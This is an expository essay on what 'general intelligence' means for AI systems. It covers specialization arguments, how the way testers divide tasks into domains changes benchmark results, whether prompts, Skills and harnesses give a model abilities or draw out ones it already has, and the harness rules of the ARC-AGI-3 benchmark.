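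So a learner needs some assumptions, and no set of assumptions suits every conceivable world. That doesn't mean it needs different assumptions for airline support and code review. Both happen in the same world, people write about both in the same languages, and arithmetic works the same way in refunds as in software. A learner whose assumptions suit this world is in a sense tied to it, but that doesn't tie the learner to a domain.

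### Are people specialists?

If no system can be good at everything, human intelligence may not be general either. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make this argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They think that evolution made people very good at what survival required, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

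Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. Programs that play far better than he does are no longer hard to write. They think Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. They also mention echolocation, which some animals do well and people don't.

They then argue that specialized AI systems will outperform general ones, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do those better. Their example of success is AlphaFold, a system designed for one scientific problem. They doubt that one AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match the specialists at either.

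One proposed replacement for AGI is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Its proponents would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They prefer this to a checklist of abilities because the number of possible skills has no limit, so nobody could finish testing them. This is close to Chollet's idea of skill-acquisition efficiency, but they object to calling the result general and to using human performance as the yardstick.

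LeCun had already argued in public that human intelligence is not general. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Brains, he wrote, "are in fact extremely general". According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the objection is that a human brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, since it could learn anything a computer could compute if it had enough time, memory and data.

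Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have too little time, memory and data to handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say this holds even if brains are like Turing machines in principle, which they don't think is obvious. Counting the possible rules for even a small problem supports this. A rule that turns the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no has to cover 1,048,576 combinations of answers, so there are 2^1,048,576 such rules. Nearly all of them have no description much shorter than a table with a million entries, and nobody could memorise more than a few such tables.

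If limits of time and memory don't count, the Turing machine argument would also count nearly every programmable machine as a general intelligence. An old home computer can run any program given unlimited memory and time, but nobody would call it a general intelligence.

Still, Hassabis's distinction between general and universal is sound, and it answers much of the paper. In ordinary use, "general" means covering a wide range, as a general store does without selling everything. The rules that people can't learn are mostly the patternless ones that make up most of the no-free-lunch average, and failing to learn them is no evidence of how someone would do in law, medicine or plumbing.

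The Carlsen example has a different weakness because it concerns how well people play chess rather than how many things they can learn. Carlsen can also cook, argue and drive, or could learn to. People also learn to prove theorems and write software, although survival did not require either.

The argument about resources is stronger, because specialised programs do often win at their own task. But it assumes that tasks only compete with each other. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they conflict. Stein's paradox, a statistical result, also favours breadth. A method that estimates three or more separate quantities can reduce its total expected error by pooling all the data. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) discusses this result but favours specialised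 systems, objecting that the result ignores the cost of computing and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from.

Calling "superhuman adaptable intelligence" a specialist's goal is also odd, because an AI that could learn to beat people at anything people do would be broader than most definitions of AGI require. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside human reach only if they have "utility", but leave others to define that term. Changing which tasks count as useful could therefore change which of two systems ranks higher on speed.

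### How many domains are there?

If "general" means broad rather than universal, we have to say how broad, which means counting domains. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that the count depends on how a use is described. Suppose a social media company uses a language model to translate posts. That use could be described as social media, as translation, or as predicting the next piece of text. Under the first description, the model seems to serve every purpose people have on social media, but by that standard the encryption software that protects their messages looks even more general. Under the last description, the model has a single use.

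Other measures have the same problem. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft treated a system as AGI if it brought in hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a bit like counting a system's uses and weighting each by its value. They point out that by this standard, Aladdin, the trading software of the investment company BlackRock, would be much more general than any language model.

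They prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to do, however complicated it is inside. This works well for the camping shop's agent, since its customers can ask for only a few things. It works less well for a language model that developers reach through a single function, which predicts the next piece of text. Under this method, that function counts as one task, so the model is classed as specialised. Yet developers can use it to request a translation, a poem or a bug fix, and counting those requests would give an enormous number.

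The number of domains testers count can change the result of a test. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and system A scores 75 in each of five domains. System B scores 99 in customer support and code review, but 60 in law, medicine and accounting, so it passes two of the five. If the testers split customer support into tents, flights, phones and banking, and B scores 99 in each, it passes five of eight. If they instead merge the original five into two domains, one with customer support and law and the other with everything else, B averages 79.5 and 73 and passes both.

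| Division | A's mean | A passes | B's mean | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five domains | 75 | 5 of 5 | 75.6 | 2 of 5 |
| Customer support split into four | 75 | 8 of 8 | 84.4 | 5 of 8 |
| Five merged into two | 75 | 2 of 2 | 76.3 | 2 of 2 |

B itself doesn't change between rows, but it fails most domains in the first, passes most in the second and passes all of them in the third, because its excellent scores offset the poor ones in the average. B also has a higher mean than A in every row, although only A would be useful to a patient.

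Splitting a domain into smaller ones cannot raise a system's lowest score, because the domain's score is the average of its parts and at least one part must score no higher than that average. But there is no natural point at which to stop splitting, and a fine enough division of medicine would include a rare disease that even an excellent doctor would get wrong.

In practice, testers often use whatever tasks are at hand. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers had treated two well-known benchmarks, ImageNet for recognising objects in pictures and GLUE for understanding language, as measures of general ability, when their tasks were largely what was convenient to collect. The title comes from a Sesame Street children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything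 Else" that leads outdoors.

### Sorting tasks by difficulty

Some researchers have tried to measure breadth without dividing tasks into domains. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should measure a model's generality instead of its intelligence. They first define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which is the model's average score weighted by the probability of each task. By that definition B is slightly more general than A, so an average alone can't be what people mean by breadth.

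Dhar and colleagues see the problem. Two models can have the same average although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, and knowing the average wouldn't help anyone predict what either will do next. They therefore turn to a measure from 2021 that separates generality from capability. It starts from a curve showing what share of tasks a system solves at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality depends on whether the successes are packed together at the easy end:

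> spread = √(2M − C²), and generality = 1 ÷ spread

C is capability. M is the same area with each slice multiplied by its difficulty, so successes on hard tasks add more to it.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Its C is 5 and its M is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25), which is 0, and its generality is as high as it can be. Another system solves half the tasks at every level up to 10, perhaps because half of them are chess problems and it can solve only those. Its C is also 5, so it is equally capable, but its M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25), which is 5, and its generality is only 0.2.

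By this measure, a system that does every simple task and no difficult ones is fully general but has low capability. If Carlsen loses to a computer at chess, that shows a limit on human capability rather than generality. To find out whether people are general, one would have to check whether there are whole fields of easier tasks that people can't do.

Dhar and colleagues' version of the formula doesn't work. It measures how widely a system's successes are spread around their average difficulty. A system that solves only tasks between difficulty 9 and 10 gets a generality of about 3.5 because its successes are tightly bunched, while a system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 gets 0.3. The 2021 formula gives the first system 0.24, which is much more sensible.

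They also offer a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains for performance across all three sports, another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and a third looks for a single underlying "athletic intelligence". The first engineer succeeds, while the second has a robot that can't play polo. But the first engineer included polo from the start, and there is no reason to think that robot would do any better at water polo, which it wasn't trained for, than the second robot did at polo.

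Taking difficulty into account still leaves us needing a list of tasks. If every task on the list is a Go position, AlphaGo could count as perfectly general. Someone also has to decide whether a disputed refund is harder than a chess endgame, and the answer may depend on whether they compare how many people fail at each or how many steps each takes. Long multiplication is hard if we go by how many people fail at it, but it is trivial for a calculator.

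### Domain-nonspecific relative to a list

Every system is tied to some domain, and there is no neutral way to average over all the domains that could exist. But if people agree on a list of domains, a pass mark and a way of testing, "not tied to a domain" can have several sensible meanings.

Given a list of domains, the weakest definition of a general system requires it to pass in more than one. A program that plays Go and reads X-rays would qualify, so this definition is probably too loose for anyone who wants "general" to mean much. A much stronger definition requires the system to pass in every domain on the list, so failing in one would disqualify it.

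A third version fits the words "not tied" best. It requires that, at any given level of difficulty, a system's chance of success doesn't depend on the domain. If it solves 80% of the easy tasks in airline support, it should solve about 80% of the easy tasks in code review and accounting. Applied to Goldfeder and colleagues' speed of learning, this version would require a system to learn every domain on the list about equally fast. Few people with a profession would meet this standard. A solicitor finds easy legal questions much easier than easy plumbing, while a school leaver finds both about equally hard.

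The list still can't include domains that don't exist yet, where the strict criterion was hardest to meet. Testers can partly make up for this by keeping a few domains secret until the system is finished. If it does as well in those as in the domains its builders prepared it for, testers at least know its breadth didn't come from preparing for each domain in turn.

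## Does a prompt give a model an ability or call up one it has?

Even when testers have kept a domain secret, they have to tell a language model at least what the job is. If the model reviews code well after someone types "Check this function for bugs", the credit seems to belong to the model. If it does so only after someone has pasted in twelve pages on how to review code, some of the credit belongs to those instructions. Under promptable generality, both count as adaptation by prompting, so a model may get credit for abilities that came from whoever wrote the prompt.

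### How a prompt acts

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the network processes all the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

> P(token) = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over the whole vocabulary

Suppose only two tokens were possible, "Thursday" with a score of 3 and "soon" with a score of 1. Since e^3 is about 20.1 and e^1 is about 2.7, "Thursday" has a probability of 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 88%. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply ends.

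The scores depend on the weights and on the text, and a prompt changes only the text. If the camping shop's software puts the record of order 4471 before the customer's question, the delivery date in the record gets a higher score. Without the record, the model would probably still produce a fluent answer, but any date in it would be a guess.

Once training ends, the weights fix how the model will respond to every possible prompt, apart from the random choice of tokens. In that sense, a prompt never gives a model a new ability. But a computer's hardware also fixes how it will run every possible program, so this doesn't tell us whether an ability comes from the network or from the prompt.

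A prompt can name the task, so that the model translates a sentence instead of continuing it. It can supply facts, such as a shop's 30-day limit on returns. It can also teach a procedure through written steps or worked examples. Most real prompts mix the three.

### Learning from examples

Prompting became popular largely because of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They put between zero and a hundred solved examples before each question and found that GPT-3 often did better with more of them. They called this in-context learning, because the examples improve the answers without changing the weights.

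GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit addition problems right with no examples in the prompt, 99.6% with one and 100% with a few dozen. One example can't teach addition, so GPT-3 must have learned two-digit addition in training, and the example mostly showed what kind of answer the testers wanted. On three-digit addition, it got 34.2%, 65.5% and 80.4% right, so the examples are more likely to have taught it something there.

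Brown and colleagues also made up a word, "farduddle," and told GPT-3 that it means to jump up and down really fast. GPT-3 then produced a passable sentence about a little sister doing farduddles. The prompt must have supplied the word's meaning, while everything else in the sentence came from training.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) left open whether the examples in a prompt taught GPT-3 new tasks or helped it recognise tasks it had met in training. Sewon Min and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) by replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones. The accuracy of the twelve models they tested barely fell. This suggests that the models mostly recognised the task, since a film review with the wrong label still shows that the job is to sort reviews into positive and negative.

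In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues consistently swapped the labels on a prompt's examples, so that "positive" meant negative. Small models largely ignored the swap, but the largest ones followed it, even though it contradicted what the words had meant throughout their training. Examples can therefore teach a pattern as well as show which task to do, at least to a large enough model.

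### Telling a model that it is an expert

Many system prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as lawyer. This adds no legal knowledge, so if the model's answers about law improve, it must already have had that knowledge.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested open models from four families on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from 26 subjects. The models answered each question with no role in the prompt and with each of 162 roles, mostly occupations but also relationships such as mother or friend. None of the roles significantly improved accuracy over having no role, and some reduced it. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than those that didn't.

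Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy significantly, but none of the methods that Zheng and colleagues tried could reliably pick that role in advance. We would expect roughly this result if roles mostly add noise, because some of 162 attempts at a four-option question are likely to be right by luck.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles lowered accuracy on the same kind of question, from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. In one case, a small model correctly calculated that two dice have a 35/36 probability of totaling at least 3. When the prompt told it to be a mathematician, it incorrectly counted nine of the 36 outcomes as totaling less than 3.

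Expert roles helped with some open-ended tasks, which another model marked out of 10. They raised the scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science questions by 0.60, but lowered the score for coding by 0.65. Hu and colleagues think that roles help with what models learn when companies train them to follow instructions, such as tone, format and when to refuse, but interfere with recalling facts learned earlier. This explanation fits most of their results, but it accounts for the fall in the maths score and the rise in the reasoning score only because they count maths as recall and reasoning as formatting.

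Their results on refusals are better evidence that prompts can only bring out behaviour a model already has. Telling a model to act as a safety monitor raised its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. But two models that had been trained further without safety examples refused nothing, with or without the role. Hu and colleagues concluded that a role can only amplify behaviour that remains after training.

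Giving a model a role can also change the style of its answers while barely changing their average score. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, law and four other fields, and had another model score the answers out of 5. The average was 4.390 without a role and 4.382 with the best method of choosing one. With that method, expert depth rose from 3.638 to 3.923, clarity fell from 4.896 to 4.550, and accuracy barely changed. No human expert checked the answers, and the ones with roles were longer, which may have led the scoring model to rate them as deeper.

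All three groups used older or fairly small models, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The results do show that telling a model "you are a doctor" changes how it writes much more than what it knows.

### Medical exams without medical training

Other prompts have brought out much more knowledge. In 2023, many people assumed that a general model would need intensive medical training to match specialised ones. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) tested this with GPT-4 and a method named Medprompt, whose three parts *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes:

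- For each exam question, software searches for similar solved questions and puts them in the prompt.
- The examples include step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 had produced itself, so the model reasons before it answers.
- The software asks the question several times with the answer options in a different order and combines the answers.

GPT-4 with Medprompt got the best results at the time on all nine sets of medical questions. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it scored above 90% for the first time and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialised models, with about 10 wrong answers in 100 instead of about 14. It needed roughly a tenth as many model calls as Med-PaLM 2, Google's specially tuned medical model.

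Medprompt's techniques include no expert medical advice and would work just as well for law exams. GPT-4 had evidently learned the medicine in training, and Medprompt got it to use more of that knowledge. Medprompt isn't pure prompting, though, because ordinary software does the searching and combines the answers. Its results also come from multiple-choice exams, which leave out most of what doctors do.

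### Written procedures

A prompt is most likely to give a model something new when it teaches a procedure. Many people now write procedures as Skills, which are folders containing a file of instructions and often scripts, templates or reference material. An agent's harness can open these folders when they seem relevant. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million Skills and tested how much Skills help.

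Li and colleagues collected 87 tasks in eight domains, most of which would take a human specialist one to four hours. People who knew the work supplied the Skills, and the testers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. Li and colleagues then ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, with and without the Skills, and an automatic test marked each result pass or fail.

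The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. MiniMax M2.7, a fairly weak model, passed 34.9% of the tasks with Skills, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 passed without them. The last column below gives the share of failures in each domain that went away.

| Domain | Tasks | Without Skills | With Skills | Gain in points | Failures removed |
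|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 50% |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 21% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 18% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 19% |
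| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 18% |

Li and colleagues think that Skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in the models' training data. That makes sense for software, where models have seen a lot of code and have good tools, but less so for finance. Without Skills, the models did worst in finance, yet Skills removed only 18% of their failures there, as small a share as in mathematics. Most domains also have too few tasks for small differences to mean much.

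Skills raised the pass rate on one intrusion detection task from zero to 81.5%. In the ten tasks with the largest gains, the useful parts of the Skills included scripts with well-chosen settings, the right source for some data and the exact file format that the test required. Skills with very long, comprehensive documentation raised the pass rate by only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact ones. Skills hurt performance on 13 tasks, for example by prescribing a heavier method than the task needed.

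Li and colleagues also had three of the combinations write their own Skills and then work only from those. Compared with having no Skills, pass rates fell by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points, while the human-written Skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Writing their own Skills might have helped if the models already knew the procedures.

Some agents never opened the files they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. Only some of the failures came from confidently wrong content, and those are the ones that bear on whether the models knew the procedures. In an earlier version of the benchmark, with 86 tasks and seven combinations, self-written Skills lowered the average by only 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. The two versions aren't directly comparable. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the later set shares only 79 tasks with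 an 86-task snapshot, and some of those have changed.

The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates how much Skills help in general, because Li and colleagues dropped proposed tasks on which Skills made no measurable difference. They also acknowledge that some of the gain might come simply from giving the model more text. The scripts are programs that somebody else wrote, so their contribution isn't strictly prompting. Still, a rise from zero to 81.5% is hard to explain unless the Skill supplied something the models lacked or couldn't find.

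### When training absorbs the procedure

People can also write a procedure into the software around a model, and a later model may not need it. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example. OpenAI entered a system named o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary school students. The system used OpenAI's general model o1 with extra training on programming problems.

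OpenAI's engineers also designed a strategy for the contest. They split each problem into its scored parts and sampled 10,000 programs for each part. They grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups with a formula tuned on past contests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs chosen at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI removed the 50-submission limit and submitted all 10,000 programs, the score was 362.14, just above the threshold for a gold medal. So the model had produced programs good enough for gold, but the selection strategy couldn't pick enough of them.

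OpenAI later ran a newer general model, o3, on the same problems without a strategy designed for the contest. The engineers sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation, and o3 scored 395.64. During training, o3 had also learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow but simple solution and comparing its outputs with those of the fast one. It had therefore learned part of what the engineers had built around o1-ioi.

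This doesn't show that prompting works better than special preparation, because o3's advantage came from much more training. The comparison also changed both the model and the strategy. OpenAI ran o3 after the contest, although it says the problems are newer than the model's training data.

Hand-made strategies are still in use. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, got gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, to gold level on the 2025 contest by grouping and ranking large numbers of programs. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines special training with a procedure that generates solutions and refines them in rounds. The same procedure can evidently be put in a prompt, in the surrounding software or in the weights, and may have much the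 same effect in each case.

### Having an ability and being able to get one

Philosophers distinguish a general ability from the opportunity to use it. A pianist on a long flight still has the ability to play the piano, although there is no piano on board. Philosophers also distinguish an ability from the capacity to acquire it. Most adults could learn Finnish, but few can speak it. Aristotle already contrasted a person who could learn grammar, a person who knows it and a person who is using that knowledge now.

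Medprompt seems to have given GPT-4 an opportunity to show medical knowledge it already had. A Skill seems more like a lesson, but a person who learns Finnish spends years on it and keeps it afterwards, while a model processes a Skill in moments and keeps nothing when the conversation ends.

A better comparison might be a trained cook with a recipe for a dish she has never made. Most people would say she can make it, because she knows how to simmer and season, but they wouldn't say that of a child with the same recipe. A written procedure is only useful to someone who has the smaller abilities it relies on, so the Skill that helped GLM 5.1 a lot may do little for a weaker model.

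Philosophers have also tried to define ability. In *Ethics* (1912), G. E. Moore suggested that saying someone could have done something may just mean that she would have done it if she had chosen to. Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm raised a well-known objection. Suppose a phobia stops someone from trying to pick up a spider. She would succeed if she tried, so by this definition she can pick it up, yet it seems that she can't. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that the objection's force comes from the structure of definitions based on trying. A chat model trained to refuse certain requests is in a similar position, because it might carry them out well if something got it to start.

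Some philosophers have adapted this kind of definition to AI by replacing "trying" with something testers can check. On their version, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, which may include a particular prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at that task. Testers check what the output is aimed at by varying the input. If it is aimed at the task, the answer should change when they change something relevant to the task and stay the same when they change only the wording.

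Suppose a prompt contains the French for "The tent leaks" and a user asks the model to translate that sentence. The model will get it right, but it might be copying. If it can't translate "The tent is dry" or "The rucksack leaks" under the same conditions, its first answer isn't evidence that it can translate. To have an ability, a model must also succeed reliably. A few winning programs among 10,000 don't make o1 a gold medallist, just as one bullseye in 10,000 throws doesn't make someone good at darts.

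Under this definition, a model has an ability if at least one prompt gets it to perform the task. Models that reliably detect intrusions with a Skill and never without it therefore count as able to detect intrusions. That may suit a security team that plans to install the Skill anyway, but it doesn't distinguish a model's own competence from competence that somebody wrote into the Skill.

### The programmable computer

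If being adaptable were enough, ordinary computers would have been general AI from the start. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing pointed out that, apart from differences in speed, one digital computer can do every kind of calculation with a suitable program for each.

The Turing machine argument about brains ran into this difficulty with an old home computer. The computer's owner can type in a chess program today and a payroll program tomorrow without changing its circuits, just as prompting a model doesn't change its weights. Under a literal reading of the definition, people can adapt the computer to many domains by its input alone.

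*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single transformer (the type of network behind most language models) of fixed size that can compute any computable function with the right prompt. For such a network, writing a prompt amounts to programming. But the proof shows only that such a network exists, not that ChatGPT is one or that anybody could find the right prompts.

The natural reply is that a language model needs far less instruction than a computer does. We can measure this by the length of the shortest input that gets a system to do a task competently. That length should be short for a capable language model on many tasks, and it is long for a bare computer on most of them. As with Kolmogorov complexity, nobody can calculate it in general, but the shortest input that people have found gives an upper limit.

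| What somebody supplies | Machine | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check this function for bugs", and the function | A language model | 28 characters plus the code | A code review |
| The invented system prompt for Fernhill Outdoor | A language model with an order lookup | About 400 characters | A support agent |
| An instruction file of median length from the Skills that Li and colleagues collected | A language model in a harness | About 4,800 bytes | A procedure for one kind of task |
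| *1K ZX Chess* (1982) | A Sinclair ZX81 home computer | 672 bytes | A weak chess opponent |
| The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each | A sufficiently powerful computer that can run the model | About 14 billion bytes | A chat assistant |

The chess program is not much longer than the shop's prompt, although it leaves out castling and a few other rules. Chess has short rules, and a simple search finds many good moves. Nobody has written a comparably short program for customer support, which has to handle whatever a customer might type. The most practical way to make a bare computer do that job is to load a language model, which then needs only short prompts. The reply therefore holds for most of the things people want from a general system, but the difference between the model and the bare computer comes from the 14 billion bytes that training put in the model,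 not from prompting.

Prompt length alone is still a poor test, because it rewards the kind of built-in skill that Chollet wanted to discount. A phone with a thousand apps can open any of them with one tap, but it can't do a job nobody wrote an app for. A language model can often handle a request nobody prepared for, such as turning a shop's returns policy into a short play for children.

Length is also a poor guide to what a text contains. The shop's price list might run to forty pages without teaching the model anything about customer support, while a safe's combination is only a few digits long but lets someone open the safe. In SkillsBench, compact Skills helped the models much more than exhaustive ones.

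It is more useful to compare the model with a new airline employee whose colleagues explain the fare rules to her. By that standard, a prompt that gives a shop's return period and refund limit doesn't count against the model's competence. But if the model also needs written advice on how to calm an angry customer, the prompt is supplying part of that competence.

Whether a model that needs a Skill lacks an ability depends on whom it is compared with. Li and colleagues describe Skills as supplying the procedural knowledge that a specialist brings on the first day of work. A model that needs a Skill to analyse river data lacks some of the knowledge a hydrologist would bring to the job. But a well-educated adult with no training in hydrology would need the same instructions, or longer ones, and might still do worse.

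## If a person has to write the instructions, whose generality is it?

Suppose a consultancy uses one model to analyse river data, audit accounts and plan deliveries, and has paid a specialist to write a Skill for each job. Each Skill makes the product broader but also contains something a person worked out. If the model can't do any of the jobs without the matching Skill, the specialists supplied much of the breadth.

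Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, make this argument about the software around a model. When a system fails at a new task, an engineer typically studies the failures, changes how the software presents the problem, adds tools and tries again. Lehmann and Vahdati think this process improves the engineer's understanding, which the engineer then builds into the system, but leaves the system's own capacity to adapt unchanged.

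Clients who get a good river analysis may not care whether the credit belongs to the system or to the person who wrote its instructions. But the difference matters when someone claims that the system is general, because that claim is partly a prediction about domains nobody has prepared it for. If experts wrote separate instructions for each of the twenty domains a system handles, we have little reason to expect it to handle another without an expert's help.

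### Games without instructions

Testing this requires tasks that nobody has prepared the model for. Chollet's measure of intelligence already discounted what designers build in, and ARC Prize, a nonprofit he co-founded, applied the idea in 135 small computer games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games' designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go".

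In one game, FT09, small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours should match a reference colour, and clicking a tile changes its colour. The player has to discover both facts by trying things. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once. The first level of every game is easy so that players can learn the basics without words.

The models do get a short system prompt, which is the same for every model and game. It tells them that they are playing a game, that they should win and how to reply, but not what counts as winning.

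ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game, also without instructions, and kept only games that at least two of them finished. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some ordinary people finished each game on their first attempt, not that a typical person would finish them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because actions measure how much experience it took to learn the game:

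> level score = (human baseline ÷ player's actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among testers who completed the level. If the baseline is 10, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The maximum is 115%, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate, and an unfinished level scores zero.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. The final score is the average across all games. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

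### The rule against hand-made harnesses

ARC Prize excludes from its official leaderboard any system that people have prepared for the benchmark. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes two kinds of preparation. The first is for particular games. ARC Prize published an extreme example, a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The second is for this type of game in general, which people can do by training the system on similar games or writing suitable strategies into its harness.

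The foundation's main reason was that it wanted to measure the model, not "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for the test. It compared the model to a person entering the testing centre for the first time, without a briefing on strategy. It also expected that a future AGI would not need this kind of help with new tasks.

A second reason was that hand-made harnesses don't reliably carry over to other games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested those harnesses on all the public games, including ones the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from a team at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without that harness. ARC Prize called this clear evidence that gains on games the builders have seen do not translate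 to unseen ones.

TR87 is an odd example of a game the researchers had seen, because it isn't one of the three the paper says they were working on. Unless they had met some version of it elsewhere, their harness did carry over to one new game and failed on another. The result still shows that a harness can make an enormous difference in one game and none in the next. It also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and choose good moves, so its 0% on TR87 without help was partly due to the setup.

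The Duke harness let the model write and run Python code to search the record of its past actions, rather than giving it a list of winning moves. That would also help an agent that does accounting, so a rule against every harness excludes general help along with help that only works for these games.

Such a rule can't exclude preparation that went into the weights. ARC Prize believes that the companies' models were trained, intentionally or not, on a lot of material resembling its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green, which is the correct colour code for those puzzles, though the prompt didn't mention the code or the benchmark's name. If a company trains a model on a million similar puzzles, its engineers have done much the same work as the author of a specialised harness, but that work is harder to see. ARC Prize tried to limit this by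 making its private games different from the public ones.

### Memory support and the two Astra scores

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI objected that the official test was holding models back. Before each move, a reasoning model produces reasoning that users don't see. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only a record of its moves and some short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

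OpenAI's engineers changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. OpenAI had an interest in the result because it sells access to its models and recommended these settings to its customers, but ARC Prize soon found a larger effect with the next model.

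That model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers to test their models. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The reasoning setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

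| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting matters a lot in the Standard harness, where scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, but hardly at all in the adapter. This is plausibly because a model that has to work out the game again every turn benefits from more reasoning each time, while one that keeps its earlier conclusions doesn't need it. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run in the Standard harness.

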